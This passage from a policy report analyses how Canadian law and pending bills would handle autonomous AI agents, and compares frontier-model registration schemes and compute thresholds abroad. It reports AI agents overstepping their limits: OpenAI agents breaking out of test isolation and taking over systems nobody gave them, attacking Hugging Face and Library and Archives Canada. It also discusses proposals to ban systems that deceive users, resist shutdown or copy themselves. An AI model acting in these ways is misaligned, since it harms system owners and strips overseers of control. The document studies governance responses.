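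Some sectoral laws apply before anyone is harmed. Health Canada assesses medical devices, including those that contain AI, before they go on sale and monitors them afterwards. The Motor Vehicle Safety Act covers AI built into vehicles. In May 2027, a guideline on the risks of relying on models, including AI models, takes effect from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers. Federal departments must follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which can require them to publish an impact assessment and ensure that a person can review decisions.

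These rules depend on the product or the institution, so the same agent can face very different scrutiny. A bank that lets an agent move customers' money will have to satisfy its supervisor that it manages the risk, while a furniture wholesaler that gives the same agent a payment card has no such supervisor.

Outside these sectors, the government offers a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build or run advanced generative AI. The code sets out principles for managing risk, and a 2025 guide for managers adds practices for safety, accountability and keeping humans in control. A company doesn't break the law merely by declining to sign the code, or by signing it and not following it.

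### Would the bills before Parliament apply to agents?

#### Bill C-34: social media and chatbots

Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. The bill would enact two statutes, a Digital Safety Act and an act creating a commission to enforce it (Torys, 2026). Most of the attention has gone to its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but the bill would also regulate AI chatbots. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the chatbot provisions include crisis intervention requirements and a ban on chatbots posing as humans.

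The bill passed second reading on October 29, and the Commons heritage committee held hearings on November 17 and 19, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*, which cites Parliament's tracker for the hearings. The bill had not then reached third reading or the Senate. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations, a complaint also made about AIDA. After the bill passes, the new regulator will likely take 18 months to set up, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*.

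Whether C-34 applies to an agent depends mainly on how the bill defines a "chatbot service". In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the blogger arcanistzed lists five elements of the definition: the system communicates over the internet, is available on a public website or application, has a conversational interface in natural language, can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and gives responses that are not fully determined in advance. Arcanistzed considers this definition too narrow because it does not clearly cover a talking toy.

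ChatGPT probably meets the definition, even when a user asks it to book a flight. But the main chatbot duties concern what the system tells people, so they would add little protection against a wrong booking. The payments agent appears to fall outside the definition because it runs inside a company, with no public website and no simulated relationship. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also not a service the public could use.

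Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons* reports that the bill defines a further category, the "online service", as a website or application that lets users interact with it but is neither social media nor a chatbot. A public website where people give an agent instructions might fit this definition. Any duties would then fall on the website's operator, and they probably would not extend to what the agent did on other people's sites.

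#### Bill C-36: privacy

The government tabled Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, on June 15, 2026. On August 25, the Parliament of Canada's official record for the bill, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, showed that it had completed only first reading and was at second reading in the House of Commons. Its status may have changed since then.

ISED describes Bill C-36 as giving Canadians stronger protection for their personal information. If the bill, like PIPEDA, applies to organisations whatever technology they use, it will cover agents and chatbots alike when they handle personal information. A company would have to comply if its agent read customers' files, but would probably have no duty under the bill if its agent deleted another firm's source code, because source code is not usually personal information.

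#### Bill C-8: critical cyber systems

Bill C-8, introduced in June 2025, would enact a Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act to protect the computer systems behind services such as banking, telecommunications, energy and transport. Operators that the government designates would have to run a cyber security programme, report cyber security incidents and follow government directions about protecting their systems. The House of Commons sent the bill to committee in October 2025, and Parliament's record shows any later stages.

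C-8 can apply indirectly to an autonomous agent, because the duties depend on what happens to a protected system, whatever the cause. If an agent disrupted a designated bank's payment system, the bank would have to report the incident, and the government could in principle direct the bank to disconnect the agent. The agent's developer would have no duty under the bill unless it was also a designated operator. The bill would not have helped the owners of DseWiki, because a small website for programmers is not a vital service.

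### Does existing law suffice?

Osler, which advises businesses, argues that Canada should start by enforcing the laws it has, since they already prohibit or regulate many of the harms AI could cause. It warns that burdensome rules could push AI development towards countries with lighter ones. This argument has considerable merit. *Moffatt* was decided without an AI statute, and a privacy complaint about an agent doesn't need one either. A company that expects to be liable for its agent's mistakes also has a reason to prevent them. And new legislation is slow. Parliament had C-27 for more than two years without passing it.

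However, Osler also recommends adding to existing law a "backstop" law that would let the government act quickly against serious, unforeseen harms and prohibit some uses outright. The government would still need to find out about those harms before it could act on them.

General-purpose agents have no regulator of their own in Canada. When it introduced C-34, the Government of Canada (2026) said that "there is currently very little that requires online services to prevent harm". This is fairly accurate for general-purpose agents, but it would be too strong for Canadian law in general, given what Health Canada and the banking supervisor already do. The 2023 companion document to AIDA similarly noted that many sensitive uses of AI fall outside any sectoral regulator and that people may never learn an AI system has discriminated against them.

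That last problem is worse with agents because victims may not know whom to sue. Neither the owners of DseWiki nor Library and Archives Canada could easily tell whose agents had been on their sites. Liability gives a company little reason to be careful if its victims can't identify it.

A lawsuit also comes after the harm. Kristie Carrier, a New Brunswick mother, is suing OpenAI in California over her daughter's death by suicide. Narcity reports that she wants the court to order the company to build hard stops into conversations about self-harm and to submit to independent safety audits. No court has tested her allegations. If she succeeds, only OpenAI will have to adopt those safeguards, whereas a statute could require them of every company before harm occurs.

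Osler reasonably objects that requiring AI companies to report what their users do could encourage them to watch private conversations more closely. The objection is weaker against a duty to report what an agent did to someone else's system, although the agent's records may also contain its user's information.

Existing law is therefore a reasonable way to compensate people for harm they can trace to a business, but a poor way to find out that an agent has gone wrong or to make sure someone can stop it. The table compares current law with the three kinds of rule and excludes pending bills. Of those bills, C-8 would add the most, though only for designated operators.

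| Kind of rule | Covered | Partly covered | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Medical devices containing AI, through Health Canada's stricter assessment before sale | Federal departments' automated decision systems, through published impact assessments | Frontier models, their developers and general-purpose agents |
| Incident reporting | Privacy breaches that create a real risk of significant harm | Incidents in some regulated sectors, under rules that are not specific to AI | Other unauthorised actions by agents, near misses and most incidents during testing |
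| Shutdown | No general rule for agents | Recalls of regulated products, and court orders in individual cases | A duty to be able to stop an agent, and a general power to order a stop |

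## What is Ottawa considering, and who wants what?

As of December 2026, the federal government has asked Canadians how it might track AI incidents and agents, but it has not proposed a law to do either. Its consultation did not ask about registering frontier models or ensuring that someone can shut an agent down. The advice Ottawa has received ranges from relying only on existing law to imposing an immediate moratorium on the newest agents.

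### A strategy without a general AI act

*AI for All*, the national strategy of June 4, 2026, aims for economic growth as much as safety. The government wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, according to NetNewsLedger's *Canada's AI Strategy Sets Big Goals, but Workplace Training Remains Uneven* (2026). It also hopes for $200 billion in extra growth over five years. In July, AI minister Evan Solomon linked growth to safety, saying that "AI adoption moves at the speed of trust".

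The strategy addresses safety through separate measures for particular problems. ISED lists Bill C-34 on social media and chatbots, Bill C-36 on privacy, $50 million to expand CAISI, and a certification programme to help people recognise responsible AI systems. Parliament also recently passed two narrower laws, one against sexualised deepfakes and one against AI-enabled election misinformation.

Narrow measures are easier to pass than a general act like AIDA, because MPs know what they would be regulating. But each covers only the problem its drafters had in mind. Certification might help a business choose a payments agent, for example, but it would not affect a prototype that is never for sale, like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

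### A consultation about visibility

The transparency consultation ran from July 23 to September 23, 2026. The Government of Canada (2026) invited comments on five subjects: detecting AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, information about how systems work, serious incidents, and the activity of agents. ISED wrote that the strategy "does not predetermine the outcomes". The result could be a law, a technical standard, a voluntary code, a change to government purchasing, or no new measure.

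ISED asks how to define a serious incident, who should report it, who should collect the reports, and whether existing schemes for consumer products, medical devices and transport are enough. It also asks how to deal with companies' worries about confidentiality and liability. Its questions about agents are who should disclose that one is in use and what records they should keep. Mandatory incident reporting is therefore a real option for Ottawa, and a nearer one than agent identifiers and activity logs, which could serve some of the purposes of a register.

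ISED describes California's requirement that frontier developers publish reports on their models, and asks what information users and businesses need. It does not ask whether developers should have to register themselves or their models with an authority. Nor does it ask about shutdown, either as a technical requirement or as a government order. The closest it comes is to suggest that companies might disclose how humans oversee their agents, but a company with poor oversight could comply by disclosing that.

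ISED says it is starting with transparency because better information can show where the government needs to step in further. That order is sensible if harms develop slowly, but this year's came quickly. The consultation opened two days after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack, and the government heard about the attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada five days after it closed. ISED's own examples are much milder. One is the shopping agent that buys too many packages. Another is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that would have let an attacker's email extract internal documents. Security researchers found and reported that flaw before the public learned of it.

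As of December 2026, ISED does not appear to have published a "What We Heard" report summarizing the responses, but some respondents have released their own submissions. The Competition Bureau, which enforces federal competition law, wants transparency rules that are proportionate, preserve competition and address harms rather than technologies, according to Borden Ladner Gervais' *AI Transparency* (2026). Incident reporting fits the last principle well because a harm triggers the duty to report, but a register based on training compute fits it badly because a compute threshold applies whether or not a model has caused harm.

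### What ministers said in the autumn

Between October and December, ministers talked mostly about research, advice and international cooperation. On October 2, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on carrying out the strategy. Its mandate includes safety, faster adoption and support for Canadian AI companies. The council can recommend a reporting law, but ministers and their departments remain responsible for policy.

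In Vancouver on November 10, Solomon said that Canada already regulates some AI, such as medical devices, but called it "a real concern" that a frontier system might go rogue and do something its makers did not expect. *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026) reports that he promised a digital regulator that would "have teeth to hold big tech accountable". If he meant the regulator in Bill C-34, it would not cover most agents.

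Solomon also said CAISI looks at model testing, model releases and incident reporting. But without a reporting duty, it can study only what companies choose to share or what is already public.

Abroad, Solomon and Carney are promoting a global board on which governments would cooperate on testing and incident reports. The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026) reported that Solomon said on September 23 that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety. By December 3, days after the government disclosed the attack on its own systems, he was calling the board urgent but would not say whether it would definitely be created. He announced $2 million for CAISI to study cyber defence, including the security of advanced agents, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

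The text of the France-led declaration that Canada joined in November goes a little further. Its signatories promise to work on a public repository of non-sensitive information about AI risk assessments, in a standard format that would let people compare models. The repository would resemble a voluntary register. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's content but that it "will never work" without regulators to follow up.

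Solomon's answer to the risk of rogue systems is to "build better AI". According to Gowling WLG, Canada has committed $150 million and Germany €100 million to LawZero, a Montréal research non-profit. The money supports the work of AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who believes he can design an AI that is incapable of going rogue. If he succeeds, future agents may be safer, but someone will still need to be able to shut down the agents already in use.

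Bengio also sits on Carney's new council. His worry about losing control of AI is well known, but neither his research on safer designs nor his seat on the council commits him to supporting or opposing registration, mandatory reporting or a shutdown rule.

### The divided task force

Before writing the strategy, the government sought advice from a 28-person AI Strategy Task Force. In memos submitted in late 2025, members disagreed about whether Canada needed new rules. *Canada's AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes a divide between industry groups that favour light regulation and academics who want legislation.

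Benjamin Bergen, then president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for growing technology firms, thought sweeping rules would come too late for Ottawa to shape the most advanced models and too early to regulate applications that did not yet exist. He also thought a long legislative process would leave companies unsure of the law. These are strong objections to another AIDA but much weaker ones to incident reporting, which doesn't try to shape how a laboratory trains its models or require anyone to predict how people will use them. Uncertainty about which applications will cause trouble is a reason to collect reports.

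Daniel Debow, chair of the policy group Build Canada, wanted the government to apply existing law and avoid new rules that could "stifle AI adoption". If it had to regulate, he wanted "clear and lightweight" rules ready within six months. Relying on existing law would leave the gap in incident reporting open. His second option is more promising because a short reporting law could meet his conditions, although six months would be very fast for Parliament.

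Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, also preferred to work through existing laws, with a new federal unit to coordinate departments. She proposed a list of observable, measurable AI risks that cause material harm to people or organisations. The government could then issue guidelines on how developers and users should evaluate and report those risks. Unlike AIDA, her list would count harm to organisations. But a system built only around material harm could miss the failed searches at Library and Archives Canada. Guidelines would also let companies decide whether to report.

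Shelly Bruce, a former chief of the Communications Security Establishment, the federal agency for electronic intelligence and cyber security, gave the clearest support for mandatory reporting. She wanted developers to be required to "report critical incidents and near-misses". She also wanted firms that run large or widely used models to meet minimum security terms, including independent assessments and a record of every component in their systems. The duty to report near-misses could have covered OpenAI's warning signs in early July.

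Cari Covent, a former Canadian Tire executive, recommended a national system to track and investigate AI mishaps beyond security incidents, such as self-driving car crashes and major errors by AI services. Covent comes from retail and Bruce from intelligence, so support for incident reporting does not match the divide between industry and academics. This makes reporting easier to adopt than a general AI act, which would reopen the whole dispute.

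Bruce also suggested the label "system of importance" for technology that is deployed nationally or widely used by civilians. Firms running such systems could get advice and technical help from her former agency. The government would need to know which systems qualify, so the proposal could lead to a small register. Unlike an ordinary register, it would offer companies help in return for being listed.

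The register with the broadest support on the task force was a public list of the automated tools that the government itself uses, which many members wanted. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees federal administration, had launched one as a spreadsheet by February 2026. Citizens can use it to see where a department uses AI, but it doesn't tell officials which private agents are running on a frontier model.

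Other members preferred incentives, such as a trust label for generative AI or government contracts for firms that meet ethics criteria. Two wanted new regulators with binding powers. Taylor Owen of McGill University proposed a digital safety commission that could audit consumer-facing AI and issue orders and penalties. Doyin Adeyemi, a law and management student, wanted bans on uses such as real-time biometric surveillance, and a commission to enforce them. Owen's concern was the safety of people using digital platforms, particularly children. An order from his commission might stop a harmful consumer agent, but an agent inside a laboratory would probably not count as consumer-facing.

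### A moratorium on the newest agents

AI Governance and Safety Canada, a non-profit, has asked Parliament for the strongest action on agents. Its founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, presented its white paper, *Preparing for the AI Crisis: A Plan for Canada*, to the House ethics committee on January 26. He told MPs that the paper does not "openly call for much new regulation" because software is hard to monitor and a good rule for today's AI may be out of date within a month. He recommended international talks and more resources for existing regulators (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026).

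He did want to prohibit some systems, including those that refuse to be shut off, deceive their users, modify themselves without notice, or copy themselves to other servers without being asked.

Six weeks later he told the House Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that such systems had arrived and that Canada should therefore place an immediate moratorium on the latest generation of agents. He also wanted Ottawa to work with AI companies, data centres and internet providers to find out which agents were active in Canada, and national security teams to develop "containment and shutdown protocols". The committee's *Evidence* (2026) for March 9 records these requests.

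Events have since supported part of his case. OpenAI's agents took over systems that nobody had given them, and his claim that publicly reported incidents were only a small share of the total looks more plausible after a year in which outsiders kept finding new ones. The evidence that agents resist shutdown is weaker. OpenAI's shutdown in July seems to have been slow because the company failed to identify every version involved, not because the agents resisted.

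The moratorium would be hard to apply. "The latest generation of AI agents" could include a laboratory's hacking prototype, a programmer's coding assistant and the payments agent, which carry very different risks. Open-source agents would also be hard to police. Tessari L'Allié accepts that domestic action alone can't protect Canadians, and wants Canada to prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign in a crisis.

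His shutdown proposal is more practical, though it makes the government's security teams responsible for stopping agents. Requiring each company to be able to stop its own agents would usually work faster, because the company already controls the agents' accounts and permissions. The government would still need a plan for agents whose operators are unknown, hostile or unable to act.

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who led a team at Anthropic that tested its AI for hidden agendas, agreed at the same hearing that very capable models could escape control. But he spent most of his time on the danger that AI will replace human workers and leave citizens with little bargaining power. Registration, incident reporting and shutdown requirements would not address that danger, because it could happen even if every agent worked as intended.

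### Present harms first

Many civil society groups object to how Ottawa consulted on the strategy. In October 2025 the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, the digital rights group OpenMedia, staff from the Citizen Lab and dozens of academics signed an open letter arguing that the consultation favoured industry and disregarded harms that Canadians already face, including weaker labour rights, automated racism, gender-based violence and mass surveillance. Some supporters then began their own "people's consultation". OpenMedia (2026) has since made a submission on transparency, and warns that unchecked corporate power over AI could be destructive.

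Rules for frontier models would do little about most of these harms. A hiring tool can discriminate even if it falls far below any compute threshold and works exactly as its buyer wants. Incident reporting could help more, but only if the legal definition of a serious incident covered discrimination and other harms to rights, not just cyber attacks.

Tessari L'Allié told MPs that dealing only with current harms is "whack-a-mole" that ignores where the technology is heading. Those focused on current harms and those focused on future risks compete for Parliament's time, but both need companies to disclose failures they would rather keep quiet. A single reporting law could cover both a discriminatory hiring tool and an agent that breaks into a server.

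The table compares the positions. A dash means the testimony above, or Hemmadi's account of the memos and the open letter, includes no position on that rule.

| Person or group | Registration | Incident reporting | Shutdown | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Not raised for frontier models | Consulted, undecided | Not raised | Trust will increase adoption |
| Bergen, Council of Canadian Innovators | Opposes sweeping rules | Opposes sweeping rules | Opposes sweeping rules | Bad timing and legal uncertainty |
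| Debow, Build Canada | Prefers existing law | Prefers existing law | Prefers existing law | New rules could slow adoption |
| Pineau, Cohere | For government's own tools | Guidelines on reporting risks | – | Canada first needs a shared account of the risks |
| Bruce | "System of importance" label | Supports, with near misses | – | Security of widely used systems |
| Covent | – | Supports national tracking | – | Mishaps go beyond security |
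| Owen | – | – | Regulator could issue orders | Safety on consumer platforms |
| AI Governance and Safety Canada | Wants agents monitored | – | Supports, and wants a moratorium | Loss of control |
| Open letter | – | – | – | Present harms should come first |

### Parliament has not taken a side

The House ethics committee has been studying AI regulation since the autumn of 2025. It does not appear to have published a report as of December 2026, so it has made no recommendation on any of the three rules. In April its chair blamed competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship for keeping it from subjects such as AI, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026). In November the committee was hearing about AI in pricing, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The AI Ethics Brief*.

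The Privacy Commissioner appeared before the committee on February 2. The briefing package in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (2026) includes principles for privacy-protective generative AI and material on synthetic media. Those subjects fit his job of protecting personal information and do not imply a view on registering frontier models or shutting down agents.

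MPs' questions at the January hearing don't commit their parties, but they show differences in emphasis. Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked how to avoid policy driven by fear, and suggested that Parliament might first have to deal with present harms such as deepfakes of children. His priorities were closer to those of the civil society groups than one might expect. Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois asked whether the world should negotiate a global ban on systems it can't control. Leslie Church, a Liberal, was interested in labels for AI content and a legal duty of care for platforms. She also asked which capabilities the law should prohibit, and this led to the subject of AI systems refusing to shut down.

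Other committees have focused on other problems. The House heritage committee made 13 recommendations after its study, including visible labels for AI-generated content, according to CKOM. The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology tabled an interim report, *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity* (2026), on June 18. The Senate had asked the committee to examine data governance, ethics, privacy, safety and social impact, a mandate broad enough to include agents. Its final report is due by December 31, 2026.

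## Which models and developers should have to register?

Anyone drafting a Canadian register of frontier models would have to start from foreign laws, which differ in what they list. The European Union lists models, New York will list companies, and China lists services. California keeps no list but requires developers to publish documents on their own websites.

The difference would matter if the payments agent began misdirecting money at forty companies. With a list of developers, an official would know whom to call at each laboratory, but not which laboratory's model the forty agents share. A list of models could help identify it if the list used the names customers see. A list of high-risk uses would probably help least, because paying suppliers is not a high-risk use under either the EU's AI Act or AIDA.

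### Models, companies or uses

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of it becoming known that the model will. This can become known before training ends because large training runs take planning and companies allocate the computing power in advance, according to the law's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

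The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It must publish and update a list of these models, while protecting trade secrets. According to the European Commission, the rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

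The AI Act also creates a database of high-risk systems. Companies that sell AI for uses such as hiring, education or credit scoring will have to register each system there before it goes on the market, but the EU has postponed the main duties for these systems until December 2, 2027. Registration doesn't depend on training compute, so an agent that shortlists job applicants would have to be registered even if it ran on a small model. OpenAI's prototype would not have to be registered, because OpenAI never offered it for any of the listed uses.

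New York will register companies under its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company must register if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates. Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services.

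The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. The office will publish the list of companies without the contacts and charge the companies for the cost of administering the law. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the lowest annual revenue at which a company must file.

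New York does not require developers to report a model's name, training compute or capabilities, though the office may ask for more information. If the law had been in force in July, Hugging Face's investigators could have confirmed that OpenAI was on the public list, but they would have had to ask the state for a contact at the company.

California uses the same two tests but has no register. Its law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires every developer above 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report includes details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public reporting with the EU, where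 developers disclose similar information directly to regulators.

Anyone can read California's reports, but a developer that wrongly decides it is below the threshold won't publish one, and the omission is easy to miss. The reports are also due only at release, which is too late for a prototype like OpenAI's. Large developers must also send the state's emergency services office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state could have learned about the prototype this way before July, but only if OpenAI had assessed that risk.

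South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, has no general register of models. Developers of models above its compute threshold, which the enforcement decree sets at 10^26 operations, must manage the models' risks and submit the results to the science ministry. Foreign AI companies above certain levels of revenue or daily use must also appoint a representative in Korea and tell the ministry who it is. The representative requirement may be the more useful one to copy for a country whose frontier models come from abroad.

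China's rules depend on whether a service is offered to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion or mobilising people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The measures exempt companies that build AI without offering it to the public, so they might not cover the payments agent or a laboratory prototype. The requirement is formally a filing duty, but in practice companies have needed to pass the authorities' review before launch, which makes it closer to licensing.

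The table leaves out South Korea because it has no general register.

| Scheme | Trigger | What the company provides | What the public sees | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Evidence that the model meets the condition | List of models | Commission keeps the list current |
| EU, high-risk systems | Intended use in a listed field | Details of the company, the system and its purpose | Most entries | Company keeps its entry current |
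| California | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports and confidential risk summaries | Reports, with redactions | New or substantially modified model |
| New York | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | List of companies | Every two years, or on a material change |
| China | Public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Details of the service and algorithm, with a self-assessment | Lists of filed services | Company reports changes |

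### How much training crosses the threshold?

A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance with a common approximation:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters are counted in the formula.

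A model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, uses:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

A model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, uses:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The smaller model is below every threshold in the table. The larger one is more than nine times the EU's threshold but 4 percent below the one in California and New York. Its developer would have to notify the EU about the model but would not have to register it in New York.

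Whether a company is covered can depend on whether all of a model's parameters are counted or only the active ones. Cohere's Command A+ has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion at a time. To reach 10^25 FLOP, Cohere would have to train such a model on about 67 trillion tokens if only active parameters are counted, but on fewer than 8 trillion if all of them are. A law based on the number of operations actually performed avoids this problem, but a registration form with a field labelled only "parameters" would not.

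### What the calculation misses

Used in this way, the formula covers only the main training run. Developers usually train a model further, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. California and New York both count this later training. If reinforcement learning added a little over 4 percent to the larger model's total, the model would cross the 10^26 threshold, perhaps months after its developer had calculated that it would not. Developers therefore need to keep counting after the main run, and the registration deadline needs to be set from the date the total crosses the threshold.

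Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses once it is running. A developer can get more out of the same model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies. The model in OpenAI's July test would have had the same training compute whether it ran as one agent or 1,200.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists this shift towards computation at the time of use among several weaknesses of compute thresholds. More efficient training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Developers can also train a model on another model's outputs, and it is hard to say how much of the other model's compute should count. A model's compute total is also a poor guide to how widely people use it.

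The most serious omission for agents is tools, such as the payments agent's card. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from large Chinese technology companies and several Western universities, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold. It treats tools, permissions and operating environments as factors that can change what counts as frontier AI.

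That is a better description of how agents become dangerous, but a developer could hardly comply with a law based on it. If a customer connects a model to a bank account and this takes the model across a legal boundary, the developer can't know. Permissions change too often for a register of models to track, and identifiers and logs for individual agents are better suited to recording them.

### Capability, revenue and users as triggers

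Compute is still used as a trigger because the alternatives have problems of their own. Bommasani and colleagues compare possible triggers by when a company can know the number, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. Compute does fairly well on all three because developers can estimate it before training, there are established methods for counting it, and data centre operators may be able to confirm it.

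A capability trigger would fit the purpose of the law most closely. Parliament could, for example, require registration of any model that can break into a well-defended computer network. But nobody can test a model until it has been built, and experts disagree about the results. If the law had required registration at a time horizon of 24 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, between 5 and 66 hours, would not have settled whether the model had to be registered. A capability trigger would also give developers a reason not to test their models thoroughly.

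Revenue is easier to check because companies already keep accounts. New York first defined large developers by compute, then switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A revenue test protects start-ups, but a company's size is a poor guide to the danger its models pose. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small organisation with a hugely influential model. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue yet could train the most capable model without having to register in New York. On its own, a revenue test would also catch large companies in other industries that were only trying AI out, which New York avoids by requiring a frontier model as well.

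The number of users shows how many people a fault could reach. The AI Act lets the Commission take users into account when it designates a model, and Bommasani and colleagues cite a figure of 10,000 registered business users. A user threshold might cover the modest model behind a popular payments agent, which a compute threshold would miss. However, it can't apply before release, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it.

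Companies should not make the final decision on whether they meet the trigger for registration, whatever that trigger is. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and few of them complied. They conclude that compute should not be used alone and works best as an easy-to-apply first filter. The EU's arrangement comes close to this. Developers above a fixed compute threshold must notify officials, who can also add models that fall below it.

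This would suit Canada better than New York's approach, and there is a practical case for the EU's lower threshold. Developers that sell models in Europe trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must already prepare a notification for the European Commission. Canada could accept a copy, but it should not expect to receive one without asking. Schwab and colleagues relay an argument that AI companies can easily give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, because they don't have to change the model itself for each market.

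Any numerical threshold will need revision. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and to consider whether companies can tell in advance whether they are covered. Parliament could avoid AIDA's vagueness by setting the initial threshold in the statute and letting the cabinet change it by regulation.

### What Canada's own AI register leaves out

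The federal register of the government's own AI tools dates from November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, coding the information in each entry about the technology, the administrative process around it and the judgment left to officials.

The entries had plenty of information about technical capabilities and expected efficiency gains, but they rarely explained how staff learned to use a system, and many did not mention that its output could be wrong. About 24 percent did not specify what data the system used.

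The Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search tool flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register, but its entry there gives almost no information about what officers do with a flag. A traveller who reads the entry can't tell whether officers may ignore a flag or whether it automatically leads to a search.

A registered system can also be hard to find if the public knows it by another name. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials have used to process visa and permit applications, does not appear on the register under that name, despite years of public criticism. Das and colleagues acknowledge that it may be listed under another description, but someone who knows the tool from news reports or a court case would search for "Chinook" and find nothing. A register of frontier models would have the same problem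 if a laboratory registered a model under an internal code name and customers knew it by a brand name.

The study is based on the register's entries, not on observation of the systems in use, so a department with a sparse entry may still train its staff well. Only 42 of more than 200 federal institutions appear on the register, but the study does not establish how many of the others use AI. Its central finding is still easy to check against the entries, and it applies at least as strongly to private developers, because they have more reason than a government department to describe their products as reliable.

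A register of frontier models could easily have the same problem. An entry for OpenAI's prototype might have listed its training compute and said that OpenAI tested it in an isolated environment, but on July 10 the entry would not have shown that the isolation had failed. A register would be more useful if it recorded who can stop the model outside working hours, whether the company already uses it internally, what tools it has during tests, and what went wrong in the last round of testing. This information goes out of date quickly, so developers would have to date each answer and correct it when it changes.

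### What would the information cost, and what could Ottawa do with it?

A high compute threshold would exempt nearly all small firms. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and a company that can spend that much on one training run can afford to register. Most firms that adapt another company's model would also be exempt under the California and New York rules, which count a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, the required amount of computation.

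A register of high-risk uses would be much harder on small firms. A ten-person firm can build a hiring tool on a rented model, and would have to register it before its first sale. If Parliament wants such a register, it could begin with deployers above a certain size or with sectors that already have a regulator.

The risk of exposing trade secrets is a more serious objection. A rival can learn a great deal about a laboratory's plans from the number of training tokens or the timing of a run. California lets developers redact trade secrets from their published reports, but they must explain the redaction and keep the full version for five years. Bommasani and colleagues suggest publishing what competitors already know and giving more sensitive facts only to the government, assuming it can keep them safe.

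The federal government can't assume that a registry would be secure after the November breach of its export permit system. A database of unreleased models and their weaknesses would attract the same kind of attackers. The best protection is to collect little information. If thieves stole a list of companies, model names, compute ranges and emergency contacts, the damage would be small. Developers could keep detailed test results until an official had a reason to ask for them.

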